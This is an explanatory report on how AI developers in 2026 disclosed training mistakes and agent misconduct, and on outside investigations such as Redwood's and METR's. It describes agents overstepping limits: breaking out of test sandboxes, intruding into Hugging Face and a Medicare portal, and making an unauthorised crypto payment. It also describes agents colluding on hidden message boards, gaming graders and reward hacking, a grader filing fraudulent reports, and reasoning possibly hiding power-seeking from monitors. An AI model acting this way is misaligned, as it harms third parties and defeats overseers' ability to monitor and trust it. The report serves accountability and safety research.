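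OpenAI had promised that this would not happen. In a post on how well models can control their own reasoning, Korbak, Carroll and Baker referred to the company's "ongoing commitment" not to put direct pressure on the reasoning of its frontier models, and named GPT-5.4 Thinking as the first model whose system card would report measurements of this ability. They may well have believed that OpenAI was keeping the commitment. But the commitment only described what OpenAI intended, and staff had no reliable way to know whether the company had succeeded until it searched its training runs.

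OpenAI ran four kinds of test to find out whether the error had done any harm:

- It compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not. They agreed about as often as two graders that could not see it and had slightly different instructions.
- It measured how easily a monitor could predict the models' behaviour from their reasoning. This score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training.
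- It trained GPT-5.4 Instant again without the fault, and the score did not change. It didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- It graded the reasoning on purpose in several experiments and looked for changes in how the models reasoned. All but one of these experiments used more affected samples than any of the released models, and the pressure was not enough to change the properties that OpenAI measured.

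Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI that the error had probably done little damage. It estimated that the tests removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about releasing the models. Its remaining concern was about rare effects the tests could have missed.

Suppose that GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the attempts that the faulty grader scored, and that the grader marked it down each time. That would be

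1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%

of all attempts, or 15 in a million. (Redwood's post gives a figure ten times as high, apparently by mistake.) A comparison of graders would not detect so small a difference, because even two graders that can't see the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time. The monitoring score might not change either, if the model continued to reason normally about everything else. Yet the model could learn never to mention the wish.

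Whether the model could learn this from so few examples depends on how much it was trained. Redwood guesses that the whole run might have used ten trillion tokens. If seeing the reasoning reversed 1% of the faulty grader's scores, which the tests can't rule out, about 1.5 billion tokens of training would have put that pressure on the model. That may be more than in almost any published experiment on how quickly grading damages a model's reasoning. OpenAI knows the real figure but withheld it as commercially sensitive.

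In this case, competition kept outsiders from judging a safety question properly. Rivals could use the scale of OpenAI's reinforcement learning to decide how much to spend, so the company has an ordinary business reason to hide it. Redwood considers that scale the most important fact missing from the report. OpenAI could have avoided the conflict by giving the figure to a reviewer in confidence.

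Redwood estimated a roughly 3% chance that the error had suppressed mentions of power-seeking or something similarly worrying. Even then, it expected that the model's reasoning would usually still reveal an attempt to do something harmful. The greater loss would be that researchers had missed a sign of misalignment, and that later models might learn from this one's outputs to omit the same things. Redwood also warned companies not to focus too much on this one mistake, because inherited habits and ordinary grading of answers may affect the reasoning more.

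OpenAI gave Redwood an early draft and edited its post to answer the most important questions that Redwood raised. It was less forthcoming about the power-seeking scenario, which its staff considered unlikely for reasons they could not share. Redwood therefore concluded that readers who assume the best of OpenAI will find the report very reasonable, while those who suspect that OpenAI chose its evidence to reassure people will not find it convincing at all.

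### What a flattering chatbot revealed about rewards

OpenAI had explained a different training mistake a year earlier. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

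Users could see this fault but not its cause. In a short first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. Its longer account, dated 2 May, explained how that feedback entered the training. OpenAI combines several reward signals, which cover such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

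In an invented example, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If feedback counts for 30% of the reward, the honest answer wins by 0.71 to 0.69. At 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, so a modest change in weighting makes training favor flattery. Several small changes that each look harmless could add up to the same result, which is how OpenAI explained the update.

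OpenAI also explained how it decided to release the update. Its automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release check for flattery, and it went ahead because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the measurements looked good.

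Outsiders learned from this that a company that rewards its chatbot for pleasing people needs another signal strong enough to limit that reward's effect. But OpenAI didn't disclose what its main signal was or how much weight each signal had, so nobody outside the company could estimate how close the earlier version had been to the same problem, or whether a later one would be any safer.

### The disclosures compared

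The table covers the two technical errors that Anthropic reported in 2026 and the two mistakes at OpenAI.

| | Anthropic's smaller error | Anthropic's larger error | OpenAI's grading error | GPT-4o's flattery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When it arose | Training of Opus 4.6, mostly late | Training of Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Mythos Preview and later models | Training of several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking | Update of April 2025 |
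| When the developer found it | By February 2026 | By April 2026 | By May 2026, in a scan of past runs | Within two days of the full release |
| Where and when it reported it | System card, February 2026 | Risk update, 7 April 2026 | Post on its own site, May 2026 | Two posts on its own site, the fuller one on 2 May 2025 |
| Who checked the account | Redwood commented on the published text | Redwood commented on the published text | Redwood, which saw a draft and could ask questions | No named outsider |
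| What it left out | The cause of the error | The cause; the share for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6; text cut to protect intellectual property | The scale of reinforcement learning; evidence for some of its assurances | The main reward signal; the weight of each signal |

OpenAI explained the flattery within a week, when millions of people had already noticed something wrong. The companies took longer to disclose the grading errors. Anthropic reported its larger error only after it had released two of the affected models, and OpenAI's scan covered runs it had already finished. Customers used these models without knowing about the fault, though the delay may have been mostly because the companies took time to notice it themselves.

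All four reports fit the theory that a company discloses information more readily when rivals have little to gain from it. A competitor learns almost nothing useful from the fact that a grader received the wrong text. It would gain more from the details the companies left out, such as the amount of training and the weights of the reward signals.

### When candour looks like failure

After Anthropic disclosed its mistake, Redwood criticized it in a post with "inadequate processes" in the title. The same post applauded OpenAI for apparently keeping its own models' reasoning free of this training pressure. Redwood cited two pieces of evidence: OpenAI's models seemed to write down their intent to misbehave quite readily, and some staff were reportedly working hard to protect the reasoning. OpenAI then disclosed that it had made the same kind of mistake. A comparison of the two companies made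 between these disclosures would have favored OpenAI partly because it had not yet reported anything.

A little arithmetic shows why silence is so hard to interpret. Suppose half of all developers have accidentally graded their models' reasoning. One developer runs a search that would find 90% of such faults, and it always publishes what it finds. If it reports nothing, the chance that it has the fault is

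(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%.

A second developer never looks for the fault, so it also reports nothing, but the chance that it has the fault is still 50%. Customers can't tell these two developers apart, and both look better than a third that searched, found a fault and published it. A customer choosing between the second and the third may be safer with the third, which knows what went wrong and can fix it.

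In its posts, Redwood names only Anthropic and OpenAI as having reported such a fault, not Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or any of the Chinese companies. Redwood was not surveying the industry, so it may have missed a less prominent disclosure by another developer. A developer that has disclosed nothing may have trained its models carefully, never checked, or found a fault and kept quiet. It may also grade the reasoning on purpose, and so have no accident to report.

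Disclosing a mistake doesn't prove that a company is honest, because it could admit small faults to seem honest while hiding serious ones. A fault may also persist after a company admits it. The share of affected episodes in Opus 4.7 was almost the same as in Mythos Preview, perhaps because Anthropic had done much of the training before it found the error.

Developers that report no training mistakes could state what they searched for, in which training runs, and how many planted faults the search caught. Customers could then distinguish a company that searched and found nothing from one that never looked, and publishing such a result would reveal very little to rivals. OpenAI has done part of this. It has promised to publish tests of how well monitors can read its models' reasoning for as long as such monitoring remains an important part of its safety strategy, and it has added these results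 to some older system cards.

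## How developers report the misconduct of their agents

Nearly all the evidence of a developer's training mistake stays inside the company, but when one of its agents breaks into somebody else's computers, the victim also has evidence and may notice and publish before the developer does. Outsiders can then compare what the developer disclosed with what others found independently. The best-documented case is the intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face in July 2026.

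### Who found the intrusion

OpenAI was measuring how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal-only research model, could exploit software flaws. It meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents got online on 8 July, shared what they learned on an improvised message board, and took over parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories.

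Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The company told users that an autonomous AI system had broken in, what the intruder had reached, and that it was still checking whether customers' data was affected. It had reconstructed much of the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know whose model was responsible.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual activity in the company's network. This activity was separate from the intrusion, but while investigating it, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. On 20 July the two companies compared evidence and realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

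Hugging Face heard from OpenAI nine days after the break-in began, and the public heard a day later. OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alert that led it to its agents, but Hugging Face's post made it hard for OpenAI to keep quiet. Hugging Face's investigation had already found traces of OpenAI's systems, so it might soon have named OpenAI. OpenAI's speed on 21 July is therefore weak evidence of what it would have done if nobody else had noticed.

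OpenAI had also missed earlier chances to act. In late May, about eight weeks before the public announcement, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June staff traced a security alert to the same kind of activity and decided not to stop the test. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. They repaired it and told its maker about the flaw on 6 July, then resumed testing on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to notice some warnings and to act on others.

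When OpenAI recognised a problem as an ordinary security flaw, it told the software's maker within a day. Security teams have long had a routine for reporting flaws to vendors, but OpenAI had no comparable routine for reporting that its agents were cooperating without permission.

### How OpenAI's account changed

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called the research model "pre-release", which suggested that customers might soon use it. On 28 July it corrected this, saying that it had never intended to release the model. It also disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other tests. OpenAI dated the update and left the original statement below it. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach argues that dated corrections are a strength because they preserve what a company knew at each point.

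OpenAI wrote in its July update that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face, which was accurate but easy to misread. In August it disclosed that a model from the same family as Astra, its next flagship, had gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The July statement remained true because that model had different post-training from Astra and its target was not Hugging Face, but customers waiting for Astra would still have wanted to know about the incident.

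OpenAI's explanation of the agents' motive changed too. In July it said that they had gone to extreme lengths to find solutions to the test. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post that accompanied its August report, it said that most of them had already obtained the right answers by cheating. They wrongly believed that the grader would check how they had got the answers, so many kept attacking Hugging Face for days. The outside investigators likewise concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how to fool the grader. This account is more worrying than the first because it describes agents trying to deceive the system meant to judge them.

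### What the August report left out

Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more detail by 24 July, when OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date. Hugging Face published a 23-page post-mortem at the end of that month, with contributions from OpenAI. Fortune (2026) contrasted the post-mortem with the seven bullet points that OpenAI released at about the same time. OpenAI published its own 37-page report on 26 August, 36 days after its first statement.

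Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, compared the two reports and found OpenAI's notably less technical. Hugging Face included lines of code and evidence from its systems, whereas OpenAI wrote almost entirely in prose, with a timeline at the end. Forlini listed three things missing from OpenAI's report:

- the prompt that OpenAI had given the agents
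- any code
- the agents' messages to each other, some of which OpenAI staff had shown at a security conference on 5 August.

The third omission matters less than it seems, because the accompanying post quotes many of the agents' messages and much of their reasoning. Some agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". Another recognised that it had no permission to harm Hugging Face, then went ahead after a fellow agent told it to.

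The missing prompt is more serious, because without it readers can't tell whether OpenAI told the agents to stay within the test environment or only to solve the task. Leaving the environment was bad either way, but disobeying a direct instruction calls for a different remedy from doing something no one had prohibited. Competition is a poor reason to withhold the prompt, since the test, a benchmark called ExploitGym, comes with standard prompt templates that any developer can use or adapt. OpenAI did not answer Forlini's question about the prompt.

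OpenAI also didn't explain why the team that saw the message board in May failed to alert the leaders who handled the July security incident. It accepted more blame in its post than in its technical report. OpenAI wrote in the report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the post that they "should have".

Hugging Face had the better evidence of what happened to its own systems and could publish most of it without OpenAI's permission. Only OpenAI could explain how its models came to behave this way, so it is harder for anyone else to supply what OpenAI left out on that subject.

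### What it disclosed about training

OpenAI told the public more about training than it usually does in a system card. It reviewed millions of past training and test runs, using models to read the agents' chains of thought, and found that some of the conduct behind the intrusion had started during reinforcement learning.

In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and received a high reward. In another, an agent had to set a post on a mock social network to a particular time, but its tools could not do this. It took control of part of its environment, changed the time and was again rewarded. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs that produced the research model.

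OpenAI trains some agents to divide up work using an official collaboration tool, and believes that they generalised from this and learned to cooperate even without the tool. Typically one agent left a note on a shared system, often as a reminder to itself, and others that found it learned that they could use the system to communicate. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant during the training run OpenAI examined, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply, and training reinforced it.

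Counting unauthorised messages would therefore not have revealed the change. OpenAI had to read the agents' messages to each other, and it did so only after the intrusion, although the training had taken place in May and June.

The test added to the pressure. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. Developers who run similar tests can act on this now by removing impossible tasks or rewarding agents for giving up on them.

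OpenAI did not publish the tasks or graders, or the share of training that used the collaboration tool. It showed the rise in serious communication for one training run that contributed to the model, so outsiders can't tell whether it also happened in other runs. Nor did it describe what alignment training the research model had received, so outsiders can't tell whether such training failed or was never done.

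OpenAI also wrote that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But it had improved the monitor's ability to recognise these behaviours after studying the incident. A monitor tuned in this way should do well on that incident, and may do worse on the next one.

### From one incident to nineteen

OpenAI was slower to disclose misconduct that had no obvious victim. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published evidence that OpenAI's agents had left about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites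 a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known about it for weeks. A few days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had reached 12 more websites. OpenAI had said that its agents had used other sites, but it had published details only of the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI then released a framework for reporting such behaviour, along with its first six cases. The company described its earlier disclosures as "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can still withhold a case, as Forlini (2026) noted in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that existing American transparency laws would not have covered these events.

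By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most had happened in May or June and that OpenAI had found or disclosed them months later. The four newest all dated from June, and OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September.

OpenAI marked two of those four as critical. In one, an agent took 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had initially refused it access. In the other, an agent changed live systems while looking up public data. In a third case, on 26 June, an agent made an unauthorised payment from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet after concluding that the owner had effectively abandoned the money. OpenAI discovered this in September and published it in mid-October, about 110 days after the payment.

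In the hospital case, OpenAI also disclosed that the model grading the agent's research had not consistently treated the unauthorised access as a problem and had marked some of the answers correct. Developers rarely publish this kind of information about a grader, and it helps outsiders understand why the agent might gain unauthorised access again.

There are signs that OpenAI now discloses misconduct faster. The most recent of the 19 cases happened on 6 October, when a model that OpenAI uses as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about a test. OpenAI found and published the case within ten days. One quick disclosure doesn't establish a trend, but OpenAI had by then extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing, which should help it notice misconduct sooner.

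### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved data that was not public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

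OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after searching billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after learning of it. (Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) seems to count 84 days by combining the American date of the breach with the Australian date of the email.) In the meantime, OpenAI published its long report on Hugging Face, which did not mention Medicare.

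OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public and described the matter as a "security vulnerability". Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials heard about it nine days after it arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese spoke publicly about the breach five days later, on 24 September. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*), and he complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The incident may also have involved three other government systems, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026).

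OpenAI told the agency more than it told the public. Albanese said that the agent had written files to a government server, and Novaknown observed that OpenAI's published account did not confirm this. OpenAI had told the agency by email two weeks earlier that the agent created a small test file there. Both sides said they had no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The file may have been harmless, but whether an intruder changed anything or only read data is a basic fact about any break-in, and the public first heard it from the government.

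Nobody in Australia appears to have detected the breach before OpenAI's email, so OpenAI informed a victim that might never have found out, which counts in its favour. But OpenAI found the breach in a search that followed the Hugging Face incident, and it might not have looked so hard without that incident. Competition explains little of the 29 days of silence, because rivals would have learned nothing from a private email to an Australian agency. A slow process for deciding whom to tell is a likelier cause, perhaps combined with reluctance to admit to another break-in.

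OpenAI's August plan did not clearly fix this problem. The company aimed to notify its own staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and expected them to pause the activity if they could not rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. It also promised to clarify who decides when to notify affected outsiders, but set no deadline for doing so.

### Anthropic's search

Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that OpenAI's announcement had led it to look for similar incidents. It reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and reported on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's statement, that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but they had internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this access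 to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had broken out of their test environment.

Hugging Face's disclosure started the public discussion that OpenAI joined on 21 July, and OpenAI's statement then prompted a competitor to search its own records. Here a rival's news also led a company to check its own safety, whereas in the race models such news is mostly a reason to speed up.

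Anthropic later widened the search to 481 million transcripts and notified everyone affected, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. Its September assessment covered four incidents, which Anthropic considered more serious than the similar behaviour described in its earlier system cards. The company was most concerned about Mythos 5, which had gone to great lengths to upload a malicious package to a public software repository.

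Anthropic disclosed more on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

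In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police had marked it as spam. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). A false tip does much less damage than a break-in, but it could waste detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person, and the police cannot correct for it until somebody tells them it is false.

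The table sets out the delays in five of these cases, counted from the day the misconduct began.

| Incident | Began | Developer knew | Affected party heard from developer | Public heard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11 July | After 9 days | After 9 days | After 5 days from Hugging Face, 10 from OpenAI |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | Within 54 days | After 83 days | After 97 days, from the prime minister |
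| Cryptocurrency wallet (OpenAI) | 26 June | After 67 to 96 days | Not known | After about 110 days |
| Grader's false reports (OpenAI) | 6 October | Within 10 days | No outside party known | Within 10 days |
| Philadelphia police tip (Anthropic) | July | Within about two months | After about two months | By 9 October |

In the Medicare and wallet cases, much or most of the delay passed before the developer knew what its agent had done. Better monitoring would shorten that part, however open the company is. The time between discovery and disclosure is the better test of willingness to disclose, but outsiders can calculate it only if the developer publishes the date it found out.

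### Why the counts cannot rank developers

The number of cases a developer publishes depends heavily on how many runs it has and how many it searches, so the fact that OpenAI has published the most does not show that its agents are the worst behaved. Suppose one company examines a billion runs and publishes 20 incidents, while another examines 10 million and publishes four. The first has published five times as many incidents, but its rate is 20 per billion runs, compared with 400 per billion for the second.

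The cases also differ in how much they cover. One of OpenAI's first six cases covers 27 occasions when a model left notes telling itself to ignore its normal constraints. Another covers an unspecified number of notes about hiding mistakes. The Hugging Face intrusion, which involved hundreds of agents, is a single incident. A developer could greatly change its total by splitting or combining cases, without hiding anything.

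If later searches find fewer incidents, the agents may have improved, or the evidence may have become harder to find. OpenAI found many of its cases by reading chains of thought, and Astra's reveal less than its predecessor's.

Companies' models can be compared more fairly when one outside body tests them all. In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, Mowshowitz quotes the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that Claude Mythos Preview tried to cheat on its tests 7.8% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6% of the time. These rates are calculated on the same basis and don't depend on what either company chose to publish. However, they only cover cheating on tests, and a model that cheats less often could still do more harm when it does.

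## What outside investigators are allowed to see

Anyone can test a released model, but finding out why it behaves as it does usually requires records that only its developer has. Some developers now let outsiders inspect part of those records. Because they do so voluntarily, they decide much of what the investigators can see and publish. METR, a non-profit evaluator, completed three such assessments in 2026. It studied Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the spring, OpenAI again after the break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic again in the autumn, when it examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research.

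### From contract to publication

An assessment begins with the evaluator and the company negotiating an agreement on its subject and on who may see what. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised METR on the structure of the spring assessment and on the agreements behind it. Once an agreement is in place, the company provides data, documents or access to models, and some of its staff answer questions. The evaluator writes a draft, from which the company can remove confidential information. The two sides agree on how to tell readers about the gaps, and the evaluator publishes the report.

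The company can limit the assessment at each of these stages by ruling out a subject before signing, declining a request for data, or cutting evidence from the draft. Readers are most likely to hear about the cuts, because METR's agreements let it disclose that a company has redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Readers learn which subjects the company ruled out only if it lets the evaluator describe the scope, as OpenAI did with METR.

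| | Four companies, spring 2026 | OpenAI, August 2026 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access | The most capable internal models; written answers to a questionnaire | About 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, with full chains of thought; talks with nine researchers | Internal benchmark scores and training metrics; about 15 interviews |
| Time | Several months | Six days on site | Eleven weeks |
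| Scope | The risk of losing control of agents used inside the companies | Seven questions about the agents' conduct between 26 June and 13 July | How far AI speeds up AI research at the company |
| Payment | METR's policy is to take none | None, but about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models | None, but free use of Anthropic's models |
| Right of approval | Each company could redact what it had shared | OpenAI could redact anything not already public | Anthropic could redact anything not already public |
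| Withheld | A full description of training, which METR could not ask for | Most of the quoted reasoning; some figures; details of how the main model was trained and used | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

### Questions that needed a reason in advance

In the spring assessment, METR concluded that agents working inside the four companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without any person's knowledge. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the access behind this conclusion as unprecedented. Ajeya Cotra, who ran the process for METR, was less satisfied. She explains in *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026) that every question had to be linked to misalignment in a way that was obvious at a glance, so her team had to work out its argument about the risk first and then write questions to get the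 information the argument needed.

This method works for dangers that somebody has already thought of. METR could ask whether a company's models had an architecture that let them reason outside human language, because researchers had worried about that for years, but it could not ask for a detailed description of the training process and then follow up on whatever looked odd. An investigator who already suspects that a coding agent hard-codes delivery dates can ask whether its grader reads the code, but one without that suspicion needs a general description of the training to notice the problem.

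OpenAI researchers later told METR that the company's agents had been improvising message boards since at least May 2026, the month METR published its spring results. A questionnaire written earlier that year was unlikely to include a question about agents leaving each other notes.

Lawyers and communications staff went over the companies' answers to the questionnaire, and METR received what Cotra calls a "Very Official Response". Because the companies could still redact their answers, only a small group within METR could see and discuss all the material for months. When the group could talk to other researchers, those researchers raised many considerations it had missed. Confidentiality therefore made the analysis worse, as well as keeping information from the public.

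METR imposes some of this isolation on itself. It explained in February that it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and that staff who work with unreleased models refer to them by codename (METR, 2026). It has good reason to be careful, since it held secrets from four competitors at once in the spring. METR (2026) also reported that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and tried to reach its internal data in May. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses. A company's lawyers could reasonably cite these incidents as a reason to share less.

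### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI announced in July that METR would assess how its models had behaved in the Hugging Face incident, as The Decoder reported. The two organisations agreed on terms on 29 July. Cotra and her colleague Hjalmar Wijk did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report.

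The return visits gave the investigators many more transcripts. They began with about 285, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received 1,196, chosen by the simpler test of whether the agent had used the main message board. To check for missing agents, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcripts in which agents had written them. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. A check like this makes it harder for a company to hand over a flattering selection, though OpenAI also supplied the copy of the message board.

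OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents, but METR reported some facts about it that OpenAI's own account had left out. In the prompt, OpenAI clearly limited each agent to one intended vulnerability and told it that any other approach would fail. The agents therefore broke a rule they had been given. It is unclear from METR's summary of the prompt whether OpenAI had also told them to stay inside the test environment.

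OpenAI kept three important subjects out of the investigation: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. All three were on a list METR had recently published of what to examine after such an incident, and six of the seven agreed questions resembled other items on that list. OpenAI's own report covered some of the training question, but nobody independent checked it. OpenAI also added a question about whether the benchmark had contributed to the misconduct. That was worth asking, since the benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be exploited in the intended way, but it was also the question most likely to give OpenAI a partial excuse.

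OpenAI also limited the investigation to events up to 13 July, when the last significant attack on Hugging Face took place. That is a natural place to stop, but it meant METR did not examine how a model related to Astra gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 of them in the public version, and METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some figures and part of the name one agent chose for itself, for the same reason. Distillation is a plausible concern about releasing whole transcripts but a weak reason to withhold another 70 or so short passages, even though these might reveal something about how OpenAI's models reason.

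Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators could not read them all and used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. METR warned that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. METR found no evidence that Sol had lied but was not confident that METR would have noticed if it had. Using another developer's model would have reduced this problem but would have meant sending OpenAI's raw transcripts to a competitor.

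### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR a much closer look at how it trains models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR listed metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing devoted to each area, scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) puts METR's effort at about two and a half full-time staff between 12 August and 29 October. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not try the unreleased models itself, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that it had not asked to.

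METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate is based partly on a composite benchmark score, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

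Outsiders can examine the benchmark analysis but not most of the other evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic described its cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert who saw it might therefore have estimated the acceleration at 1.3 or 3, and readers can't tell which figure the evidence better supports.

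The assessment still revealed something that Anthropic had not made public. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but readers would hardly have guessed from it how close the estimate was to two.

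Anthropic uses the pace of research as an early warning of danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's warning threshold.

OpenAI and Anthropic had similar rights to redact, but METR reported that OpenAI had made no important cuts beyond those noted in the text, while Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence. Competition probably explains much of this difference, because the evidence at Anthropic concerned what makes its research faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details could show other laboratories how to speed up.

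The amount of redaction is a poor measure of openness. OpenAI had less need to redact evidence about training because it had excluded most of that subject from the start, whereas Anthropic let METR study training and then withheld much of the evidence from the public.

### Are these investigations independent?

One critic of the August investigation blamed OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. The critic preferred the model of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States and can compel companies to hand over evidence. An aircraft's manufacturer may help with the investigation but cannot edit the findings.

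METR is partly independent of the companies it assesses. It is funded by donations, has a conflict-of-interest policy and does not charge the companies. According to Brinsa, it also kept control of its methods and conclusions at Anthropic. But its free use of models is more of a problem than it may seem, because METR could not have completed the August investigation in the time available without AI analysis. For that, it relied on OpenAI's credits and on OpenAI's willingness to raise its usage limits.

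METR also needs companies to invite it back. In its August report, it acknowledged with unusual frankness that concern about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future had affected its drafting, editing and redaction decisions. OpenAI commented on the report's emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response. METR responds to doubts about its independence by saying that it stands by its substantive claims, and that OpenAI was forthcoming and set a good precedent by sharing so much data.

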